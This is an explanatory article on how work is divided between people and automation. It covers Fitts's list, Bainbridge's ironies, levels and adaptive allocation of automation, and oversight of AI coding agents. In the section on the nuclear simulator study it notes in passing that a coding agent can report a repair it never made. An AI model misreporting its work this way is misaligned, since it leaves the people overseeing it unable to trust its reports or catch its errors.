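# Who adapts to whom when AI agents and human workers share tasks

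## How work is divided between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which a machine does. Engineers began to study it systematically around 1950, for air traffic control, and later for cockpits, chemical plants and the control rooms of nuclear power stations. It now matters for programming and office work too because of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps with tools, without a person specifying each step. However people divide the work, the machine has to adjust to the person, the person has to adjust to the machine, or both have to adjust.

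A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop's payment page. The agent searches the code, runs the program, edits four files and runs the tests. It can adapt by stopping for approval before it deletes anything, following the project's written conventions, or giving a beginner longer explanations than an expert. The developer adapts too. She learns to phrase requests narrowly, cuts big jobs into pieces she can check, and writes more tests. After some weeks she may read only the agent's summary and skip the code. She chooses some of these changes, but others, such as no longer practising debugging, happen without her deciding on them.

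Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describe this two-way change as co-adaptation, in which people deliberately make a tool and then adapt to it, and the two change at different speeds. A coding agent can change overnight when its maker releases a new model, while a developer's skills take much longer to change.

### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts framed the question of how to divide work between people and machines in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. He proposed listing the functions a system needs and asking whether a human operator or a machine should perform each one. To help answer that, his report compared what humans and machines each do better. Engineers also call this comparison MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), and Inagaki (2003) reprints it in *Adaptive Automation*.

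| People do better at | Machines (of the 1950s) do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
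| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Much of the left-hand column is now out of date. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (2025), a systematic review of allocation methods for the nuclear industry, notes that machines now match or outperform people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. It suggests that designers may have to place tasks on a continuum, case by case. The list is easy to update, but the method has other problems.

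Inagaki cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who pointed out that a designer dividing tasks needs to know how people and machines compare in the particular setting, and that such data mostly do not exist. Sheridan would stop treating people and machines as competitors but keep the facts about what each does well, since the two complement each other. The comparison can also change over time, because an operator who outperforms the machine at nine in the morning may not do so after a long shift or when rushed.

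In the cruder traditional alternatives, designers either automate everything that technology permits and leave the rest to the operator, or automate a function only where a machine costs less than a person. Neither method accounts for what the resulting job is like to do, and Inagaki notes that operators may be unsure whether a function is theirs or the machine's.

The question of who should adapt goes back to Fitts, who wanted to do more than sort tasks. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, quote his complaint that engineers had perfected their machines and "hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". They trace three remedies back to him: training, design and automation. Training changes the person to suit the machine, design changes the machine to suit the person, and automation takes the person out of that part of the work.

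### What automation does to the rest of the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject dividing a job by a list because it assumes that a machine can take over one part and leave the others unchanged. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

Suppose a developer used to spend one hour a day deciding what to build, four hours writing code and one hour checking it. If an agent takes over the writing, the other two tasks change, and each may well take more than an hour. She used to settle many details of the design while she wrote, and now she has to settle them beforehand, in words. She also has to check code she has never seen, rather than code she wrote an hour ago.

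Hollnagel and Dekker say that subtraction would be safe only if the parts did not interact or wear appreciably. A bulb in a lamp roughly meets that condition, but an operating theatre does not. They show this with a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The equipment's standard arrangement did not let the teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and called that window up. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, though somebody had to rebuild it every time. The people had done all the adapting, but a list of functions would show no change, because the machine still displayed blood pressure and a person still watched it.

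The objection means that the list can't predict the job that will remain, but comparing abilities is still useful because the developer needs to know what her agent does badly. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together", which is probably the better question but gives designers much less to calculate with. Looking back in 2013, Hancock and colleagues thought that the field had answered the sceptics by learning to reassign functions in real time, though Hancock conceded that this was still controversial.

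### Stages and levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) accept that automation changes human work but still offer designers a method. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer then decides separately for each stage how much to automate.

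Inagaki gives examples from aviation. At the first stage, sensors may detect an engine fire during take-off, but the system delays the fire bell until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet because an alarm at the wrong moment can do harm. At the second, a navigation display draws an arc where the aircraft will begin its descent. At the third, a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb, and the pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. They fly it themselves because the system cannot move the controls.

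Engineers describe the amount of automation on a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and may inform the person afterward. It always does so at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if its own program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

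A single coding agent can work at several levels at once. It might read any file without telling the developer, suggest one design for the developer to accept, run commands only after approval (level 5), and tidy the formatting and report it afterwards (level 7). Hancock and colleagues combine stage and level into the degree of automation, which rises as the machine gets more authority and as it acts at later stages. A higher degree is usually expected to improve routine work and make failures harder for people to handle, but not all experiments find that failures become harder to handle.

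Automating the last stage can sometimes be the safer choice. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a terrain warning, but they had left the speed brake extended from their descent. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brake could have prevented the crash.

### Static, adaptive and adaptable allocation

A static allocation, a division of work that designers fix in advance, suits a cockpit badly. In Inagaki's account, pilots usually control both the direction and the height of the aircraft at take-off, hand over height to the automation during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. With a static allocation, designers would have to automate neither function, both, only direction, or only height for the entire flight, and none of these options is practical.

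These pilots have an adaptable allocation, which the person can change while the work goes on. In an adaptive allocation, the system makes the change in response to something such as the operator's workload or performance, or a change in the surroundings. A coding agent is adaptable if the developer can set how often it stops for approval. It would be adaptive if the software loosened that setting by itself after the developer had approved fifty edits in a row.

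The adaptive idea came out of a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in cockpits, which began in 1974 at the University of Illinois. The investigators kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. William Rouse, who worked on the problem, recalled that frustration with the lists led to the question of why a task should be permanently assigned to one party when either could often do it acceptably.

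Shifting work between people and machines during a task does not necessarily help. Inagaki describes pilots who had set up an automatic landing before strong winds forced them to switch to a runway that lacked the equipment for it. They had to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. The work moved from the machine to the pilots just when they had the most to do. An adaptive system should prevent this, but it can do so only if it has the authority to move work without asking, which conflicts with the principle that a human should keep final authority over automation. Inagaki doubts that argument alone can settle who should decide, and calls for models and experiments.

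### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to the person who remains in a largely automated plant. Research on AI agents still builds on it.

Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, for which the designer may have provided little support. The operator must also check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone who can.

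Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, an effect researchers call skill decay. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but by then their skill has faded and their workload has grown.

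Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. They acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern about the next generation of operators. The people who first monitored automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants depended on those skills, which later operators could not be expected to have.

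Operators of manual plants might also come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in quickly doesn't have that time, and so lacks what later researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in the system and what will happen next.

An operator who only watches while a computer does the difficult part of a task will struggle to supervise it. Laboratory studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A worse problem is that designers install the computer because it makes these decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check them in real time. The operator can judge only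 whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to evaluate them.

Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Experiments support her point about the limits of vigilance, and studies of process operators support the contrast between novices and veterans, but she reported the fear about later generations only as a concern. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't feasible. The design standard of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, similarly requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

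Bainbridge was also wary of schemes that reassign tasks between the operator and the computer during the job. The operator has to know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment, or the same confusion arises as in a badly organised human team. She quoted an older observation that is hard to reconcile with adaptive designs. People overrode the computer much more often under heavy loads than under light ones, when they let it do most of the work.

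### What AI agents change

Conventional software accepts only certain inputs, so its users have to adapt to it. As Hollnagel and Dekker put it, the design forces the user to function like a machine as well, choosing from a menu. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language removes most of that burden, and the harder adjustment for the person is now judging what the agent has done.

Oversight means monitoring a system, judging its work, and intervening or taking over when needed. Bainbridge's operator could at least compare the plant's temperature with a target value, because engineers can put one on a display. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), points out that long texts and programs often have no single correct version to check against.

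The number of steps an agent takes makes it harder to oversee. The overseer of an older AI system typically judged one output, such as a risk score. An agent produces a plan, a series of tool calls, intermediate results and a commentary on its own reasoning, all faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible system could take, so testing before release can't cover them all, and somebody has to judge the work while it is going on.

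The user usually has to supervise the agent. Watching the process was the operator's job in Bainbridge's plant, but the developer has to repair a payment page while she approves the agent's actions, checks their accuracy and foresees their side effects. She also does much of the function allocation, because with each request she decides to delegate a task or part of one. Fitts gave that decision to engineers, who made it once, at the design stage.

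Mitchell and colleagues describe how people cope with overseeing agents. Users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues go on to argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires.

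## Fixed and changing divisions of work compared

With a static allocation, a designer has to choose one degree of automation for both normal operation and failures. More automation is expected to improve routine work but make recovery from failures harder. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. While the system works, surgeons should be faster and more accurate with a highly automated version than with a simpler one. If it fails or makes an error, their performance should drop more with the highly automated version.

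### What a higher degree of automation does

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether performance follows this pattern. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, in settings such as process control, air traffic control and the supervision of drones. The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with rankings instead.

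For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. Then they ranked the same conditions by their results, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

N is the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher result, D is the number in which it had the lower result, and T is the number of ties. If an experiment has three degrees of automation, and the highest degree has a higher result than the other two, which tie, then C = 2, D = 0 and T = 1, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. A value of +1 means every step up in automation raised the result, and −1 means every step lowered it. The team averaged these values across the experiments.

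| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after an unexpected return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit to routine work is the best supported of these results, with 12 of the 16 experiments finding one. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two, and the average change is barely statistically significant. The workload result narrowly misses significance, and in two experiments people found the more automated version much harder work.

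The average rank correlations show how consistently results moved in one direction, but not how far they moved, and a designer needs to know both. Suppose a more independent setting on a coding agent saves a developer ten minutes per task, but the agent fails badly once in every hundred tasks. She saves about 16 hours for each failure, so the setting is worthwhile only if a failure loses her less than 16 hours more than it would have under closer supervision.

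Onnasch and her colleagues also looked for a degree of automation below which people get the benefits without the risks, and did not find one. Earlier researchers had recommended medium levels as the best compromise. In the pooled data, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

### Choosing the action

Some steps seem riskier than others, though. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In those six, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a return to manual work dropped to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation selects actions.

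They explain this with the finding from memory research that people remember things better if they produced them themselves. Operators who only receive the automation's choices can work without keeping track of the situation, but those who must choose each action have to keep track of it, so they have that knowledge when the automation fails.

A coding agent could stop on either side of this boundary. It might trace a payment error to one function, explain the fault and leave the repair to the developer, who then has to understand the function well enough to change it. If the agent also chooses the repair, she can approve it while understanding the code much less well. On this evidence, she would do better to let the agent search and explain freely but make some of the choices herself, at least for code she may have to repair in a hurry.

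The −0.90 figure calls for some caution because the team picked these six experiments after seeing the overall results, and only two of them appear to have tested a return to manual work. The explanation is plausible and the direction fits the rest of the data, but two small experiments can't establish how steep the drop is.

### A test with expert operators

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. None of the experiments included prior training in which the automation failed. Real operators have years of experience, work in crews and know their plant, so they may well cope better.

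In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. The crews used a computerised system that helps operators carry out written procedures, in four versions ranging from manual to highly automated.

Each crew first ran a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew was supposed to notice this and shut a second valve that blocks the same line. Later in the scenario, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief valves into use again, and the crew had to handle the same fault in a more stressful situation. If the crew was slow, the temperature would fall rapidly and the plant would lose coolant.

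Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. They warned designers against applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues, including Onnasch, replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working as designed. A system that helps people manage faults might be expected to help more as it does more. To test the effect, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system itself disappear or give wrong advice.

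Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared those ratings with experts' judgement. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experimenters had not measured routine performance, so they could not examine that side of the trade-off. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the experimenters had given too little weight to the operators' reports of feeling more out of the loop as the automation increased.

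Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two further test scenarios, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect, and again found no difference in response times or task performance. The added data largely answer the complaint about numbers, but not the one about what failed.

Still, a failure in the surrounding equipment is a realistic case. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor fed false readings to software that then worked as programmed. A coding agent can likewise get stuck because the payment company's server is down, which resembles what happened to the nuclear crews. It can also report a repair that it never made, and the experiment provides little evidence about that. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect extends to complex workplaces.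 Designers have a fairly consistent pattern from students doing simple tasks, and one good simulator study of experts that tested a somewhat different question.

### How an adaptive system decides to switch

If no single degree of automation suits both routine work and failures, the system could change the degree as conditions change. In adaptive allocation, the system repeatedly estimates how the person or the task is doing, compares the estimate with a rule, and moves some work if the rule requires it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, describes the usual rule, in which the system takes on more work when the pilot's workload is too high and gives some back when it is low, to keep the pilot engaged.

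Workload is hard to measure because it depends on the person as well as the task. According to *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, it rises when the task demands more or the person's capacity shrinks. Training increases capacity over the long run, and fatigue reduces it. The same radar picture might therefore leave a rested expert with little to do and overwhelm a tired beginner.

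In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1991 report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues compare four kinds of trigger that designers can use to change the division of work.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | More targets appear on a radar display | Follows what is happening in the task | The person may not need any help |
| Performance | The pilot starts to make more errors | Responds to this particular person, even in situations nobody foresaw | Reacts only after performance has dropped, and needs frequent actions to measure |
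| Physical state | Heart rate or brain activity changes | Gives continuous readings, perhaps before performance drops | Depends on how well the readings reflect workload |
| Model of the person | A model predicts that two tasks together will be too much | Designers can prepare it in advance | Depends on the theory behind it, and complex work may need many models |

A system that adapts to a person's actions needs to observe them frequently, which is a serious difficulty in highly automated work. A pilot steering by hand constantly makes small corrections, which the system can compare with the intended course. A developer supervising an agent mostly approves edits. If she has approved fifty in a row, the agent may be doing excellent work, or she may have stopped reading. Software that loosened its approval setting after fifty approvals would do so in either case.

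Events are easier to detect, but the same event can be a reason to give work to the machine or to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues treat a critical event as a reason for the machine to take over some tasks, because the pilot is about to be busy. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, recommends event triggers for emergencies because they put a person in control when critical decisions must be made. A designer can satisfy both by automating the routine tasks and leaving the decisions to the person. But if the system returns the whole job to the person in an emergency, it recreates Bainbridge's problem of the operator who has to take over a failing plant.

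Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) propose turning automation on or off based on a prediction of how well the person would cope if it failed now. Most triggers instead react to strain or errors that have already appeared. In simulated air traffic control, the team examined whether workload, fatigue and trust in the automation predict how accurately and quickly people detect conflicts between aircraft after a failure. A trigger based on such predictions would respond to a person's readiness to take over, which matters more for safety than whether they feel busy.

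Once a trigger fires, the system has to move a suitable amount of work. *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types and adaptation* (2013) distinguishes complete reallocation, partial reallocation and partial transformation. In a complete reallocation, a coding agent might take over the whole repair of the payment page. In a partial reallocation, it might take over only the tests. In a partial transformation, it might leave the repair with the developer but change her task, for instance by giving her three possible causes to choose from. The smaller changes keep her partly involved in solving the problem.

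### When switching causes trouble

When an adaptive system takes over a task to reduce a person's workload, it can remove its own reason for keeping the task. Suppose the system estimates workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and takes over a task whenever the estimate passes 70. Without that task, the person's workload drops to 55, so the system hands the task back and the estimate rises above 70 again. A designer can prevent this cycle by setting a lower threshold for returning the task, so that the system takes it at 70 but returns it only below 40.

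A wide gap means fewer switches and longer spells in which the person does not do the task. Parasuraman and colleagues call the two extremes short-cycle and long-cycle automation. They expected people to be more likely to lose their skill and their working understanding of the task when cycles are long. Short cycles give people more practice but also more handovers, and something can go wrong at each one.

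A person may not expect the system to change the division of work. Johnson warns that operators may fail to step in because they assume the automation will handle a problem, even though it has already reduced its own role. This is mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about what the machine is doing. In one experiment she reviews, the automation changed modes so often and with so little apparent reason that people wondered whether it was broken.

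Triggers that react to performance can also be unpleasant to work with, and can add to the workload they are supposed to reduce. An operator who makes a small error may be able to correct it, and may resent a system that takes over at once. Johnson reports that some participants seemed to worry about losing control whenever they faltered, which may have raised the effort and frustration they reported.

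Designers have several partial remedies. Johnson recommends that the system always show its current mode and preferably the reason for it, such as high workload. The system can wait to act until it detects two signs of trouble, such as a drop in performance together with high workload. It can also offer help and wait for an answer. Vogl and colleagues ask for clear signals and ample warning before control shifts between person and system. These suggestions are sensible, but they give an overloaded person another message to read, and in an emergency there may be no time for ample warning.

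### What a spell of manual work can do

In the 1991 report, Parasuraman and colleagues described the benefits of adaptive automation as largely untested and ran an early experiment. They gave 24 non-pilots a flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks that involved steering to follow a target, monitoring the engines and managing fuel. In each of four 30-minute sessions, the participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one or more automated for the next ten, and then returned to manual work.

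A common flaw in such studies is that participants can forget about a task once it is automatic. To avoid this, the experimenters asked people to report small deviations in the automated task. Participants reported about 40 percent of them, which the experimenters took as a sign that people were still supervising, although they did not report more than half.

Automation improved performance on all three tasks, but reliably only early in the experiment. With practice, the novices got steadily better at the manual work, while their performance with automation did not improve consistently, so the advantage of automation shrank. Returning to manual work after ten minutes did no measurable harm, but ten minutes is probably too short to lose a skill, especially for people still learning it.

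Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, asked whether doing a task by hand for a while makes people better at watching a machine do it. Participants again flew a simulator with three tasks. This time they steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to deal with a fault, and participants had to catch those failures. The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions.

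In one adaptive group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then gave it back to the machine. The experimenters called this model-based allocation because they had set the time in advance for the whole group. In a second group, which used performance-based allocation, participants took over for those ten minutes only if they had been detecting too few failures. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

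For the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were poor at noticing failures. After ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the task was automated again. The experiment had 40 minutes left in which to observe the improvement, ten in the second session and 30 in the third.

This is some of the best evidence that changing the allocation can help people oversee a machine. It supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on control in every shift. It also suggests that an adaptive system need not be very sophisticated, since the group that switched at a fixed time improved too. A developer could get the same kind of interruption on a fixed schedule, for example by repairing every tenth bug herself.

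It is less clear why it worked. Handling the engine task may have reminded people how the gauges behave, taught them to take its faults seriously, or broken the monotony. The control groups had no interruption, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. If monotony was the main problem, a short break might work almost as well. The improvement was also in attention over less than an hour, so it doesn't show whether occasional manual work would preserve a developer's ability to debug over a year.

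### How much to automate, and for how long

Any scheme of this kind must set how much the machine does during its turn and how long the turn lasts. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the two separately. Their participants controlled a changing process and, as a second task, monitored a display. They had automation at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time and worked entirely by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

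The level of automation mainly affected how well people did the control task and their situation awareness. People controlled the process best with low-level automation. They had better situation awareness at intermediate levels, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The length of time under automation mainly affected how high the workload felt and how well people monitored the second display. The longer the machine controlled the process, the more attention people could spare for that display.

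Kaber and Endsley found that designers could not simply combine the best level of automation with the best length, because low-level automation did not perform best when it ran for 60 percent of the time. A team that introduces an agent would have to test the combination it intends to use. It also has to decide which work matters most, since a developer who leaves an agent running for most of the morning may answer her colleagues' questions better but know less about the payment page.

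People in the experiment had more situation awareness but performed no better. This also complicates the nuclear dispute, in which both sides treated awareness as a sign of how well operators would cope. Awareness may still help when something unusual happens, but a higher awareness score does not by itself show that an allocation is safer.

None of these early experiments fully tested adaptive allocation, with the possible exception of the performance-based group in 1996. Kaber and Endsley alternated manual and automated control for set proportions of the time, and the 1991 team switched every ten minutes. They showed what happens when work moves back and forth, but not that a system can recognise the right moment to move it.

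### Whether the system or the person should switch

An adaptable allocation lets the person decide when to change the division of work, so the system doesn't have to recognise the right moment. The person knows things that no sensor measures, such as having dealt with a similar fault last week. But Vogl and colleagues point out that deciding on the allocation and changing the settings adds work when a pilot already has too much to do.

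In experiments published in 2012 and 2013, which Johnson summarises, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues compared adaptable automation, where people change the division of work themselves, with automation that changes it for them. Neither approach had a clear advantage on the main task under low stress. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation used more active strategies and felt more confident. When the system switched in response to poor performance, participants sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than when events triggered the switch or they controlled it themselves.

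These findings favour letting people turn the automation on and off themselves, though mostly because of how they worked and felt. A confident operator may still leave the automation on for too long. More active strategies are a better sign than confidence because they keep the person involved in the task, but they matter for safety only if that involvement helps when something fails.

Some designers combine the approaches. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a scheme in which the system normally chooses the level of automation, but operators can overrule it if they see the need and have the time. This hybrid improved performance in simulated work with a robotic arm, where it was compared with fixed, adaptive and adaptable allocations. It also partly resolves Inagaki's worry about authority, because the system can act without approval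 when the operator is too busy to respond, and the operator can still overrule it when there is time.

A similar hybrid would suit a coding agent. The software could ask for more approvals before risky steps, such as changing a database, and fewer before routine ones, while the developer could tighten or loosen the setting whenever she liked. But she would have to remember to do so. If she got used to the default, she might never use the override, and the hybrid would become an adaptive system in practice.

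### What the pooled results show

Johnson's meta-analysis is the broadest attempt so far to quantify these benefits. She searched for experiments published between 2000 and August 2025, found 280 records, read about 50 papers in full and kept 35 studies. Each compared a changing allocation with a static one or with manual work.

She reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. Task performance improved by about 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a changing allocation did better than roughly 64 percent of people without one. Measures of safety, such as situation awareness and recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30. Workload fell by about 0.50, the largest benefit, and trust in the automation rose by about 0.40.

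Johnson gives wide 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.60 for performance, 0.05 to 0.55 for safety and 0.25 to 0.75 for workload. The true benefit to safety could be moderate or close to zero. About half of the studies found that people did their main task faster or more accurately. The gains tended to be larger when demands varied a lot, and there was little to gain when static automation already worked well.

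Johnson also found that triggers responding to the person's state brought the strongest gains, followed by event triggers, while performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. This agrees with what Sauer and colleagues found about anxiety and fatigue. But her ranking compares results from different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants, and she gives no separate figure for each trigger.

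Her inclusion rules make the averages harder to interpret. She treated switching by the system and switching by the user as the same condition, so the pooled results can't show which of them should control the switching. She also combined static automation and manual work into one comparison condition. People who get help part of the time will usually find the work easier than people who get none, so some of the workload benefit may come simply from having help. A comparison with good static automation would be more useful to a designer, but the averages don't isolate it.

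Johnson's single-author conference paper also does not list the 35 studies, so other researchers can't check the selection or repeat the calculations. She says she calculated how much the results varied between studies, but does not report those statistics. Her reference for Kaber and Endsley's experiment gives the title of one of their older papers. The direction of the results is believable because it agrees with the individual experiments, but the exact figures should carry little weight.

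The most serious gap is that none of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two took the automation away afterwards and tested how well people did the task alone. In one, people who had used adaptive automation did about as well as those who had used static automation. In the other, manual performance declined slightly after adaptive automation, apparently because the machine had handled the critical parts and left people with less practice.

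That second result, though slight, points to a weakness in the usual rule. A system that takes over whenever the workload gets high does the hardest parts of the job and leaves the person to practise the easy ones. A developer might write simple functions by hand every day while the agent steps in each time she is stuck. Her share of the work could look healthy even if she had not struggled through a difficult bug for months. An adaptable system would let her keep some of those bugs, but she would have to choose to do so even when the agent could fix them in minutes.

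Johnson nevertheless concludes that well-designed adaptive automation protects people's skills, but her results do not support this. The 1991 report had already listed maintaining skills among the supposed benefits that nobody had properly tested. Testing it would mean letting people work with an agent for months under different divisions of work, then taking the agent away and giving them the kind of problem it used to solve.

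## AI systems that adjust to the person

Most of the adaptive systems described so far reassign work according to how busy or accurate someone is at the moment. A machine can also adjust to what a particular person does well, what she wants, or how willing she is to change her plan. To do this, it has to estimate these things, usually from a limited record of her behaviour.

### Leaving a case to the person

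In learning to defer, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where software filters out the obvious cases and human moderators screen the rest.

Their method trains a classifier, which picks an answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether the model or the person has the final say. The training aims to minimise the errors of the pair, so the model's mistakes count only when it answers and the person's only when she does. If Y is the correct answer to case x and M is the person's answer, the best rule is to defer when

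max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model's best answer y is right, and the right side is the probability that the person is right on a case like this one.

Suppose a hospital has 100 chest X-rays, of which 60 are clear and 40 are blurred. The model is right on 95 percent of the clear ones and 70 percent of the blurred ones, while a radiologist is right on 90 percent of the clear ones and 85 percent of the blurred ones. Alone, the model gets 85 scans right and the radiologist gets 88. If the model reads the clear scans and defers to the radiologist on the blurred ones, together they get 57 + 34 = 91 right, and the radiologist reads only 40 scans.

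A simpler system would defer to the radiologist whenever the model's confidence was low. That would be a mistake if the radiologist were right on only 60 percent of blurred scans, because the model would still be right more often. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can also include a penalty for asking, which matters for a coding agent because each question interrupts the developer.

If a designer trains the model first and adds the deferral rule later, the model's training includes cases that the person would have handled. In simulated data with two groups of cases, the expert handled one group as well as possible, and the model was too simple to learn both. Training the model and the rule together beat training them separately by about 6 percentage points, provided the joint training ignored the cases the expert got right.

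The gain was smaller in a test on photographs. The researchers simulated an average person by drawing from labels that real people had given the same photographs. The simulated person alone was right 95.2 percent of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3 percent of the time. The model labeled about half of the photographs itself and got 99.2 percent of those right, so the main benefit was roughly halving the person's work. A system with separately trained parts scored 95.1 percent, no better than the simulated person alone.

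Such a system needs examples of the expert's own decisions, as *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) notes. A developer who delegates nearly all her debugging produces few such examples. If she gets worse at debugging, old examples will make the system overestimate her and send her bugs she can no longer fix. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), by Mozannar, Sontag and others, proposes a training method that doesn't penalise the model for failing to learn cases the person gets right. This helps the model complement her, but if her skill fades, neither of them may handle those cases well.

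### Learning what someone wants from her edits

Many tasks, such as choosing the tone of an email, have no correct answer to train on, but the system can learn from the user's edits to its drafts. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao and colleagues infer a written description of a user's preferences from her edits and add it to the model's instructions. If a developer keeps deleting long comments from an agent's code, the description might list a preference for brief comments, which she could read and correct.

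The alternative is to retrain the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses ways to do this that use each edit as up to three kinds of training data. An edit can serve as evidence that the user prefers the edited version to the draft, as an example for the model to imitate, and as a score for the draft, which is lower the more the user changed.

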